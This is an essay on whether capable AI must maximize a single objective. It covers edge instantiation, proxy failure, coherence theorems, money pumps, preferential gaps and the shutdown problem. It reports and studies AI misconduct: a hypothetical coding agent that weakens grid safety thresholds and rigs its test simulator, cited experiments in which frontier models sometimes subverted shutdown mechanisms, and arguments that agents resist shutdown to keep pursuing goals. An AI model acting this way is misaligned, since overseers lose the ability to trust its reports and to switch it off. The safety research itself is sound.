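# Must Capable AI Be a Coherent Maximizer? Arguments That It Need Not Push Objectives to Extremes

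## The argument that capable AI will push its objective to an extreme

One of the oldest arguments in AI safety for expecting catastrophe starts from the claim that a sufficiently capable AI will behave as a maximizer, picking whichever option scores highest on its objective. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will be imperfect, and the highest-scoring option may be one that nobody wanted and nobody can undo. The worry predates the field, and *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quotes a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people "had better be quite sure" about the purpose they put into a machine if they cannot effectively interfere with its operation.

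Critics mostly attack the first half of this argument, the step from capability to maximization. Some deny that the mathematics of rational choice requires a capable system to be a maximizer. Others think such a system can stop at a "good enough" result or limit how hard it searches for a better one. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, has proposed that very capable AI could consist of a collection of bounded services, with no single system pursuing a goal of its own.

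### Expected utility, maximizers and proxies

Suppose someone can choose between a sure 25 dollars and a ticket that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If every dollar is worth the same to the chooser, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, which is higher than the sure payment's 25. If extra dollars matter less the more one has, the value of a sum might instead be its square root. The ticket then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the sure payment has 5, so the chooser prefers the sure payment. Two choosers with different utility functions can therefore rank the same bets differently without either making a mistake.

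A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility it can find. No real system examines every option, so a more capable maximizer examines more of them and predicts their results better. Russell describes this picture, in which an intelligent system is a rational agent that perceives and acts to achieve its objectives as fully as possible, as the consensus of AI research in recent decades. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it formal support in 1944, when they showed that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.

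A proxy is the measurable objective that designers give a system, or train it on, in place of what people want. People also use proxies outside AI. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Economists call the usual problem with proxies Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In AI, the proxy may be a score that a programmer wrote by hand, or a neural network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

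### Edge instantiation

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that when a powerful maximizer pursues a proxy, the highest-scoring solution will tend to be a strange extreme that meets the stated objective but misses its point. He named this failure "edge instantiation" in a wiki page of the same title, last edited in 2016.

His first example came from a real proposal. The researcher Bill Hibbard had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with molecule-sized smiling faces. A given amount of matter yields more faces if each one is smaller, so the plan with the most faces uses the smallest ones. A search for the maximum leads systematically to odd cases like this, and the vagueness of the word "smile" would not by itself have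 this effect. A system that picked at random among all the things that fit the word might produce an odd result or an ordinary one.

The second example borrows from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron, with four buckets of water in mind, and it floods the workplace. In the simplest version the designer wrote an objective that rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so that 4,000 buckets score higher than four. (Yudkowsky argues that even a goal with only two scores, 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else, would not reliably stop the flood.)

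A designer who foresees the flood might add a rule that the machine may move no more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The machine then uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which build more machines, and those flood the workplace. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes the general pattern. If a system ranks option X first, and a designer adds a penalty P meant to rule out everything like X, the new first choice may well be X′, the option most similar to X that escapes P. How often this happens depends on how many options are similar to X. A programmer can check every square in tic-tac-toe and be certain that none can substitute for a forbidden one, but can't check every option in a workshop full of tools and materials.

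One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the same problem, doubts that real patches are as brittle as the 50-kilogram rule. The commenter argues that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write a semi-general patch, or to see when they should fix the model instead. That is a fair answer for failures that engineers have already seen, but Yudkowsky is concerned with the ones they haven't. A more advanced system searches a larger space of options than its designers can picture, and a system that had only ordinary ways to make people smile during testing may gain extraordinary ones later. Its good record in testing would then show only that the bad options had been out of reach.

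The argument rests on two assumptions that Yudkowsky states explicitly. The first is that capability does not bring good goals with it, so a very capable system can still be indifferent to what its designers meant. The second is that human values are complicated. If they were simple, someone could write them out in full, and the most extreme option by that measure would be the best one.

### When the best option lies at an edge

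*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a comment for the website Edge, describes the same tendency. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution "highly undesirable". The variables compete for the same resources, and any resources the system uses on a variable outside its objective do nothing to advance that objective.

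Whether a maximum lies at an extreme depends on the shape of the objective. Suppose a system divides 13 hectares of land between x hectares of wheat and y hectares of forest. If the objective is linear, say 3x + 2y, each hectare of wheat adds 3 points and each hectare of forest adds 2, however much of either there already is. The best plan is therefore all wheat, which scores 39 points, while a mix of 9 hectares of wheat and 4 of forest scores 35. If both have diminishing returns instead, as in 3√x + 2√y, all wheat scores about 10.8 and the same mix scores 13, the highest possible score. The first hectares of forest now add more than the last hectares of wheat, so a system that maximizes this objective as hard as it can will still keep some forest.

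Diminishing returns protect only what the objective includes. If the objective leaves out the forest and keeps only 3√x, the best plan is again 13 hectares of wheat. On the full measure, which counts the forest, people then lose 2.2 points out of 13, a loss but not a catastrophe. If their lives depended on having some forest, the same plan would kill them. So the example supports Russell's claim as he qualified it, with "often" and "may", but whether an extreme plan is a disaster also depends on what people need.

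An extreme solution is not always an error. The post *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that some behaviour that looks like this kind of failure is in fact optimal, and that people fear such results because they implicitly know they left key information out of the objective. If people really valued land at 3x + 2y, planting only wheat would be right.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's observation into theorems. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the system's proxy objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They proved that if the system's optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher. They give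 the example of a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure. Overall utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

They also gave conditions under which the loss becomes arbitrarily large. Neth objects that these conditions require the unmentioned attributes to have very low minimum values, and that they exclude any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. In Neth's example, people want the highest possible total of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, under the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends at about 4.25 of happiness and no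 beauty. People who started with 3 of each see their total fall from 6 to 4.25, while people who started with 2 of each gain slightly. Neth therefore proposes a different condition, which is that the world currently has some amount of an unmentioned good, and losing all of it would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever else they gained. Under that condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse. I think most people would grant the condition for most proxies anyone has used, though the theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

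A proxy can also fail without leaving any variable out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. People give 0.9 to the state where both trains run straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states where one train turns, and 0 to the state where both turn and crash. The system's values match theirs exactly in the first three states, but it gives the crash 1.0, so a strong enough optimizer will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong state is enough to allow such an outcome. The more states people regard as perfect, the more error the proxy can contain before this becomes possible. The size of the error matters as much as its rarity. A proxy that is accurate in almost every state can be dangerous if it is badly wrong in one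 the optimizer can reach, whereas maximizing a proxy that is never off by more than 0.05 leads to a state at most 0.1 worse than the best one available.

### The argument in six premises

With these pieces in place, the case for catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Capable systems avoid dominated strategies, meaning courses of action that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the system cares about and better in none.
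2. Systems that avoid dominated strategies are coherent: their preferences can be represented as maximizing the expected value of one utility function.
3. Coherent systems are goal-directed. They reliably act to bring about certain outcomes in the world across varied circumstances.
4. Such systems search hard for the option that scores highest.
5. Under an imperfect proxy, that option is an extreme that people would reject.
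6. The result is catastrophic, and people cannot correct it.

This argument depends on all of its premises, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any of them, though other arguments may support the same conclusion.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most developed formal treatment of the argument's later links. They study objectives that score outcomes, rather than those that score actions directly, such as training a system to imitate what people do. Catastrophe in their model requires competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective.

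Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy objective is to keep outages low and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the risk of a serious blackout grows. Marklund and colleagues concede that most recorded reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task) has been benign, and that designers can usually patch a failure once they find it. But they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

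They support this with a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe proxy must contain. Roughly, the bound is the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes a designer would have to list before reaching one that the system can bring about. For the coding agent, they suggest the list might need millions or billions of entries. The simplest version of the proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is far from how people or trained models learn. A second version lets the system generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number can stay just as large. The bound also assumes premise 4, that the agent picks exactly the policy with the highest expected proxy score. When they weaken that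 assumption and keep the agent close to harmless default behaviour, they find that even a poor proxy can do some good.

Premise 6 needs its own support, since people could switch off a machine that was flooding a workshop. Russell relies on an observation by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is switched off. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out an explicit chain from proxy failure to loss of human control, but makes it conditional on this kind of reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The case for premise 6 would be much weaker for a system with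 no lasting goals, or with little power to resist.

The main objections target premises 2, 3 and 4. Critics of the coherence theorems deny premises 2 and 3. They argue that a system can avoid dominated strategies without having preferences that fit a single utility function, and that even a system whose preferences do fit one need not be steering the world towards anything. Advocates of satisficing, in which a system accepts any option good enough by a fixed standard, deny premise 4, as do those who propose other limits on how hard a system optimizes. Yudkowsky lists limited optimization among the possible escapes from edge instantiation, along with objectives that cover everything people value and systems that avoid large impacts, but he considers it an unsolved problem. Drexler's model of AI services casts doubt on both premises 3 and 4, because a service that performs a bounded task on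 request need not have any goal beyond that task and does not need an open-ended search.

Most of these critics accept that AI systems exploit their proxies, and the evidence for this is hard to dismiss. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes decades of surprising behaviour by AI systems and calls for systems that learn the spirit of a task as well as its letter. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between the proxy and the true objective, and that this doesn't require deliberate deception. Neth, who thinks proxy failure is hard to escape, explicitly sets aside whether AI systems are utility maximizers. One can accept that proxies fail, and fail more subtly as systems improve, and still doubt that a capable system must exploit every such gap to the limit.

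## Coherence: what the theorems and money-pump arguments establish

The second premise of the case for catastrophe is that any system that avoids dominated strategies has preferences that fit a single utility function. This premise is the argument's main link between capability and maximization. Its defenders usually cite mathematical results that they call coherence theorems. The mathematics is sound, but people disagree about the theorems' assumptions, and mostly about whether a capable agent must be able to rank any two options.

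### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery with only one entry. The theorem assumes that these preferences satisfy four axioms.

1. Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
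2. Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 60% chance of X to a 60% chance of Y when the other 40% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentages.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when the chance of Z is high enough.

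An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. The proof constructs this function. For someone choosing among prizes from nothing to 100 dollars, it sets the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 100 dollars at 1. Completeness and continuity guarantee that this person finds some chance of winning 100 dollars exactly as good as a sure 25 dollars. If that chance is one half, then 25 dollars has a utility of 0.5. Independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with the matching chance of 100 dollars, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of 100 dollars. That overall chance is the lottery's expected utility. The square-root chooser from the earlier example fits this description, since the ticket's 0.3 chance of 100 dollars is less than 0.5, the utility of 25 dollars.

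The theorem holds in both directions, so if an agent breaks even one axiom, no utility function can represent it in this way. But the function only describes the agent from outside, so an agent can satisfy all four axioms without storing a utility function or calculating with one.

### The argument from avoidable losses

The theorem does not explain why an agent would obey the axioms. Omohundro gave a reason in 2007, arguing that any agent whose choices do not maximize expected utility has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources for no benefit. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

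Yudkowsky made the same argument at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines someone who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, which leaves them with the original slice and one penny less. A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent finds each trade acceptable but is sure to lose overall.

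In a second example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3. If apples have any value to her, her strategy is dominated, because she would have had 3 more apples and as many oranges if she had not traded. Yudkowsky argues that whenever no consistent set of exchange rates explains someone's trades, some rearrangement of those trades would have left them with more of one thing and no less of anything else. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but he thinks that a machine much smarter than people may look coherent to them anyway, because they would not be able to spot its mistakes.

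Both examples involve an agent that accepts trades it should have refused, so we learn little from them about an agent that refuses such trades because it has no view on how many apples an orange is worth.

### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI safety had cited as coherence theorems. He concluded that none of them proves that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy.

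The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms, including completeness, to a utility function, and makes no reference to dominated strategies or losses. The same is true of a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which also starts from axioms but derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one that pays a dollar on tails, so they lose 30 cents however the coin lands. This shows that their degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't constrain what they want.

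The complete class theorem comes closest to the claim. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each possible observation. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible state of the world a nonzero probability. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are already complete and transitive. Thornley finds a similar gap in Omohundro's derivation, which overlooks completeness and so assumes that an agent without cyclic preferences can rank all outcomes.

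One commenter thought that Thornley's main claim, that there are no coherence theorems, was mostly a dispute about words. The commenter argued that any plain-English summary of a theorem will leave out some assumptions, so the writers Thornley criticised had not necessarily made a mistake. The commenter also proved a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for switching between any two states of the world, and no trader can make money by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started. Then an agent that would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley answered that this rules out only cycles. The commenter had already pointed out that the proof assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch. They agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made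 a serious error. What matters for premise 2 is their agreement that the theorems leave open what happens to an agent with incomplete preferences.

### Preferential gaps

An agent with incomplete preferences has at least one preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them is slightly improved. Thornley contrasts this with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one of them if it gains a dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

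Even when an agent has to choose, its choice may not reveal a preference, because a person can pick between the egg and the album arbitrarily. To find out whether they are indifferent, we would have to add the dollar to the egg and see whether they now reliably take it.

Decision theorists doubted completeness long before anyone applied it to AI. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) traces the doubts back to Savage in 1954, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. These theorists asked whether a rational person needs complete preferences. The AI argument depends on the further claim that a capable system will have them, which its proponents usually support with a money-pump argument.

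Suppose an agent scores each option on two scales and prefers one option to another only if it is higher on both. Let A = (3, 2), A-minus = (2, 1) and B = (1, 4). The agent prefers A to A-minus. It has no preference between B and either of the others, because B is lower on the first scale and higher on the second. No utility function fits this pattern. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, A and A-minus would both have the same utility as B, but A would also need a higher utility than A-minus.

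The agent holds A, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no objection, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it goes from (3, 2) to (2, 1), a loss on both scales, even though it never traded for something it liked less than what it held.

But the agent's preferences never forced it to make either trade. Thornley suggests it could follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Once the agent has given up A for B, the rule forbids A-minus, so it keeps B. Keeping B doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

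Thornley shows that the rule won't clash with the agent's preferences, even in a longer or more complicated series of trades, provided that those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turns down A and then has to choose between X and Y. Since it plans ahead, it would have turned down A only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If X is worse than A, the rule requires it to take Y. This would clash with its preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A. An agent that doesn't know what trades are coming may still end up worse off, but the fault may then lie in its knowledge and not in its preferences.

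In *Pick the sugar*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley similarly argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He starts from a puzzle about someone who finds it impossible to compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari.

### A stronger money pump

Thornley's rule makes an agent's choice depend on options it no longer has. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality and assumes that only the options still available should guide a choice. On this view, an agent holding B has no reason to refuse A-minus just because it once had A. Gustafsson accepts that the simple money pump does not force the agent to lose, but he argues that the agent should protect itself by keeping A, since trading it away might leave the agent with something worse and cannot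 bring anything it prefers.

He then gives a case in which this caution works against the agent. It adds two options to the example, A-double-minus = (1.5, 0.5), which is worse than A-minus, and B-minus = (0.5, 3), which is worse than B. The agent starts with A, and a trader offers it A-minus, A-double-minus, B and B-minus, one at a time and in that order. The trading ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer, and the agent keeps A if it refuses all four.

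A careful agent reasons backwards from the last offer, B-minus. It has no preference between B-minus and A, so it might end up with either. It will therefore accept the earlier offer of B, because refusing could leave it with B-minus and cannot lead to anything it prefers to B. When the trader offers A-double-minus before that, the agent is choosing between A-double-minus and B, and again it might take either. It will therefore accept the first offer, A-minus, because refusing could leave it with A-double-minus and cannot lead to anything it prefers to A-minus. The agent ends up with A-minus, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

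An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids the money pump by refusing every offer. It knows that if it refuses B, the rule will later stop it from taking B-minus, so it will keep A. Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He concedes that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he sees no reason why rationality would. He argues that by the time the trader offers B-minus, the chance to take B has gone, and regretting it would be like worrying about a sunk cost.

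This may be right about what rationality requires, but premise 2 is about what capable systems will do. A designer could build an agent that always breaks ties by Thornley's rule, and that agent would keep A. An agent that ignored its past would lose to the trader, so a process that selected for avoiding losses would, if anything, favour the agent with the rule.

### The other three axioms

Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms matter too, because a system might have complete preferences and still fail to maximize expected utility. He begins with cyclic preferences. Suppose it is 1955 and you prefer a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate professorship at 5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at 6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean can charge you 20 dollars each time you swap your post for one you prefer. After three swaps,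 you are back in your original post and 60 dollars poorer.

A common reply is that you would see this coming. Foresight does defeat the dean's simplest scheme, but he can ask for money up front instead. Suppose you hold the full professorship, and the dean offers to let you keep it for a 20-dollar fee. If you refuse, he will offer you the associate post, and if you refuse that, the assistant post. You know you would accept the assistant post if it came to that, since you prefer it to the full professorship. So you would take the associate post when he offered it, because you prefer it to the assistant post. Your choice now is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship minus 20 dollars. You prefer the full professorship even after paying the fee, so you pay to keep a job you already had.

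Transitivity also rules out patterns without a full cycle. Someone may be indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, yet prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson assumes that when someone is indifferent between two options, adding any small cost to one makes them prefer the other. On that assumption, this person prefers one lump to two lumps with a tiny charge, two lumps with that charge to three lumps with a slightly larger charge, and three lumps with the larger charge to one lump. These preferences form a cycle, so the dean's scheme works on this person too.

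For independence, he considers someone who prefers a sure million dollars to an even chance of 3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of 3 million to a two-in-three chance of one million. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each. Suppose this person holds the one-in-three chance of 3 million as a two-stage lottery, with a two-in-three chance of reaching an even gamble for 3 million. They know that if they reach the gamble, a trader will offer them a sure million for it and they will accept. Their lottery therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of one million, which they like less than a one-in-three chance of 3 million. They will pay a fee now to rule out the later offer, although they could have kept the original lottery for free by refusing to trade.

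Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence, in the forms the theorem needs, rely on his argument for completeness. Thornley infers that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps have not established the other axioms either. Some weaker requirements survive, because the arguments against cycles and against the reversal in the million-dollar example don't need completeness. An agent with preferential gaps therefore still has reason to avoid both.

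Continuity is different because Gustafsson has no full money pump against people who violate it. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar. This violates continuity. Gustafsson shows that someone with such preferences would pay the same fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk, which he describes as almost a money pump. He adds that a person who valued one outcome infinitely more than another should be willing to pay any finite amount for the smallest change in its probability, which seems fanatical.

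The philosopher Adam Bales argues that "almost" is not enough, because a person who pays a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death gets what they paid for and so suffers no sure loss. He imagines an AI that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. It might pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of such suffering, but an adversary would find it hard to exploit. If someone demanded 100 pounds and promised an infinite reward, the AI would still have to consider whether this was the best use of the money, given that the person was probably lying. Bales still thinks expected utility can be useful for thinking about AI. He suggests that researchers could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or use formal models without it.

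Incomplete preferences can also lead to choices that look odd even when no one loses anything. In the two-score example, an agent might compare gambles by averaging each score. A coin flip between A and B averages (2, 3), which is higher on both scores than a sure option of (1.5, 2.5). The agent therefore prefers the coin flip, although it prefers neither A nor B to the sure option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent with incomplete preferences must either violate independence or sometimes prefer one gamble to another when it prefers no outcome of the first to any outcome of the second. This counts against incomplete preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent follows a dominated strategy.

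### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reason to doubt that preferential gaps will last. They argue that a system with incomplete preferences would do better by its own standards if it completed them. Wentworth had once argued that such a system is like a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and that nobody could exploit it.

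Their example is a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They change pizza only if both prefer the new one. Suppose they have mushroom and can reach pepperoni only by first trading for anchovy. John refuses that first trade, and David would refuse the second, so they get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

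They can fix this with a contract. Suppose that on 60 evenings they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on another 40 they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they eat mushroom on 60 evenings and anchovy on 40. Under the contract, John lets through a random two-thirds of the anchovy offers, and David lets through all the pepperoni offers. They then eat mushroom on 20 evenings, anchovy on 40 and pepperoni on 40. The contract has in effect replaced mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer, on 40 evenings. The committee now acts as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, at least on the evenings when John lets the offer through.

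Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They also argue that a system without this pattern already behaves like a utility maximizer. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, since the system has an incentive to complete them. But they list several problems with the argument. For example, it oddly assumes that the committee members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. It also requires the members to agree about which offers are likely to come.

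Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the problem, not the incomplete preferences. A committee that knew both offers were coming would accept anchovy to get pepperoni, and would need no contract. If it didn't know, it would never learn that it had missed the pepperoni, so it would have no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents usually look ahead without knowing exactly what offers they will get, and that small decision trees leave out this uncertainty. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Taking anchovy is then a gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. If the agent has no preference between that gamble and mushroom, keeping the mushroom is not self-defeating.

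Whether keeping the mushroom counts as a dominated strategy depends on the definition of dominance. Another commenter pointed out that someone who keeps the mushroom may regret it if the pepperoni offer would have come. This worry is reasonable, but the gamble could also end with anchovy, which the committee does not prefer to mushroom. Thornley concedes that a designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that doesn't, and that training might do the same. Whether training completes real systems' preferences is a separate question from whether those preferences would lead the systems to complete them on their own.

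### Petersen's results

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the decision theorist Sami Petersen aims to prove that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps. He proposes a rule that he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent that follows it rules out any open plan that leads to something worse than another open plan. It also rules out any plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. It can then choose freely among the rest. In the two-score example, the agent that has traded A for B will not go on to A-minus, because that plan was worse than keeping A. If the pizza committee knows that both offers are coming, it will not keep the mushroom, because it can get pepperoni.

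Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. This holds for an agent that makes a new plan at each step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. It also holds, without that restriction, for an agent that works backwards from its predicted future choices. Ordinary backward reasoning is not enough without the part of the rule about earlier plans. The results put no limit on the size or complexity of the decision tree, which helps to answer Wentworth's complaint about small trees. PhilPeople lists Petersen's later article on choice without completeness as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

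Another worry is that an agent like this avoids losses only by coming to act as if its preferences were complete. Each time it chooses between options it cannot compare, it rules out some later choices, and after enough such decisions it may have no freedom left. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is not a problem when the agent knows what choices it will face. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

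Trammelling can occur when the agent meets options it had not thought of. Suppose it gives up A for B, expecting no more offers, and is then unexpectedly offered A-minus. The rule now makes it refuse, even though it has no preference between A-minus and B. Petersen proved a limit on trammelling. If the options fall into separate groups, so that the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, then its choice always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. The proof doesn't cover the two-score agent, because its options don't divide this way. An option of (4, 5) is better than both A and B, although the agent can't compare A with B.

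In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth argued that the proposal only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start, and from then on it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. If people care about what the agent does, it doesn't matter that it could have picked a different plan.

Wentworth has a point about any single series of choices, because one can nearly always find a utility function that fits what the agent did. But across many choices, an agent with preferential gaps can show a pattern that a utility maximizer can't. It can reliably choose A-plus over A, yet sometimes choose A and sometimes B when offered those two, and sometimes choose A-plus and sometimes B when offered those. A utility maximizer that chose both ways between A and B would have to be indifferent between them, so it would always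 choose A-plus over B.

### Using gaps to allow shutdown

Thornley is interested in this question partly because he wants to use preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

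Thornley proved that an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. He also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. His theorems assume complete preferences, which make an agent neutral about shutdown only if it finds running for a short time and running for a long time exactly equally good. The slightest improvement to either would break the tie.

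A preferential gap is less fragile. Thornley proposes training agents to prefer one outcome to another only when the agent runs for the same length of time before shutdown in both. Such an agent would still prefer doing its task well to doing it badly, but it would not give up anything to hasten or delay shutdown. Its options also fall into separate groups, one for each length of time, as Petersen's limit on trammelling requires.

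There are two serious difficulties. Thornley himself points out that the agent would have no reason to preserve its gap. If it came to prefer longer runs, it would make choices that its present self does not object to. Wentworth objects that the agent might start by choosing a plan that leaves the button unpressed, and then stop anyone from changing the plan. Petersen's theorems don't settle this, since they guarantee that the agent avoids losses by its own standards, not that it lets people interfere.

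Benavoli and colleagues would also give up continuity. They propose an AI that puts obeying its shutdown instruction ahead of every other goal, so no amount of success at its task could make up for disobeying. When the instruction is to stay on, the AI prefers to stay on. These priorities violate continuity because the AI won't accept even a tiny chance of disobeying in exchange for a large gain elsewhere. They believe this solves the shutdown problem in theory but acknowledge that it is hard to teach a system such a preference from examples of human choices.

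## Goal-directedness: what coherence would predict and what pushes systems toward it

Even if a capable AI system satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including completeness, the case for catastrophe still depends on its third premise, that a coherent system reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes in the world. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence doesn't imply this, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

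### A utility function for every behaviour

Shah constructs the function explicitly. Take any system, and suppose we know which action it would take after every possible history of the world. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 if it would not. The system then scores 1 at every step, and nothing could score higher, so it maximizes U perfectly. This works for a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, and for one that always picks whichever option has the label "A". (One commenter noticed a gap. If the run can end early, a single wrong move that prolongs it might earn more points later. Giving the system zero for every step after its first wrong move closes the gap.)

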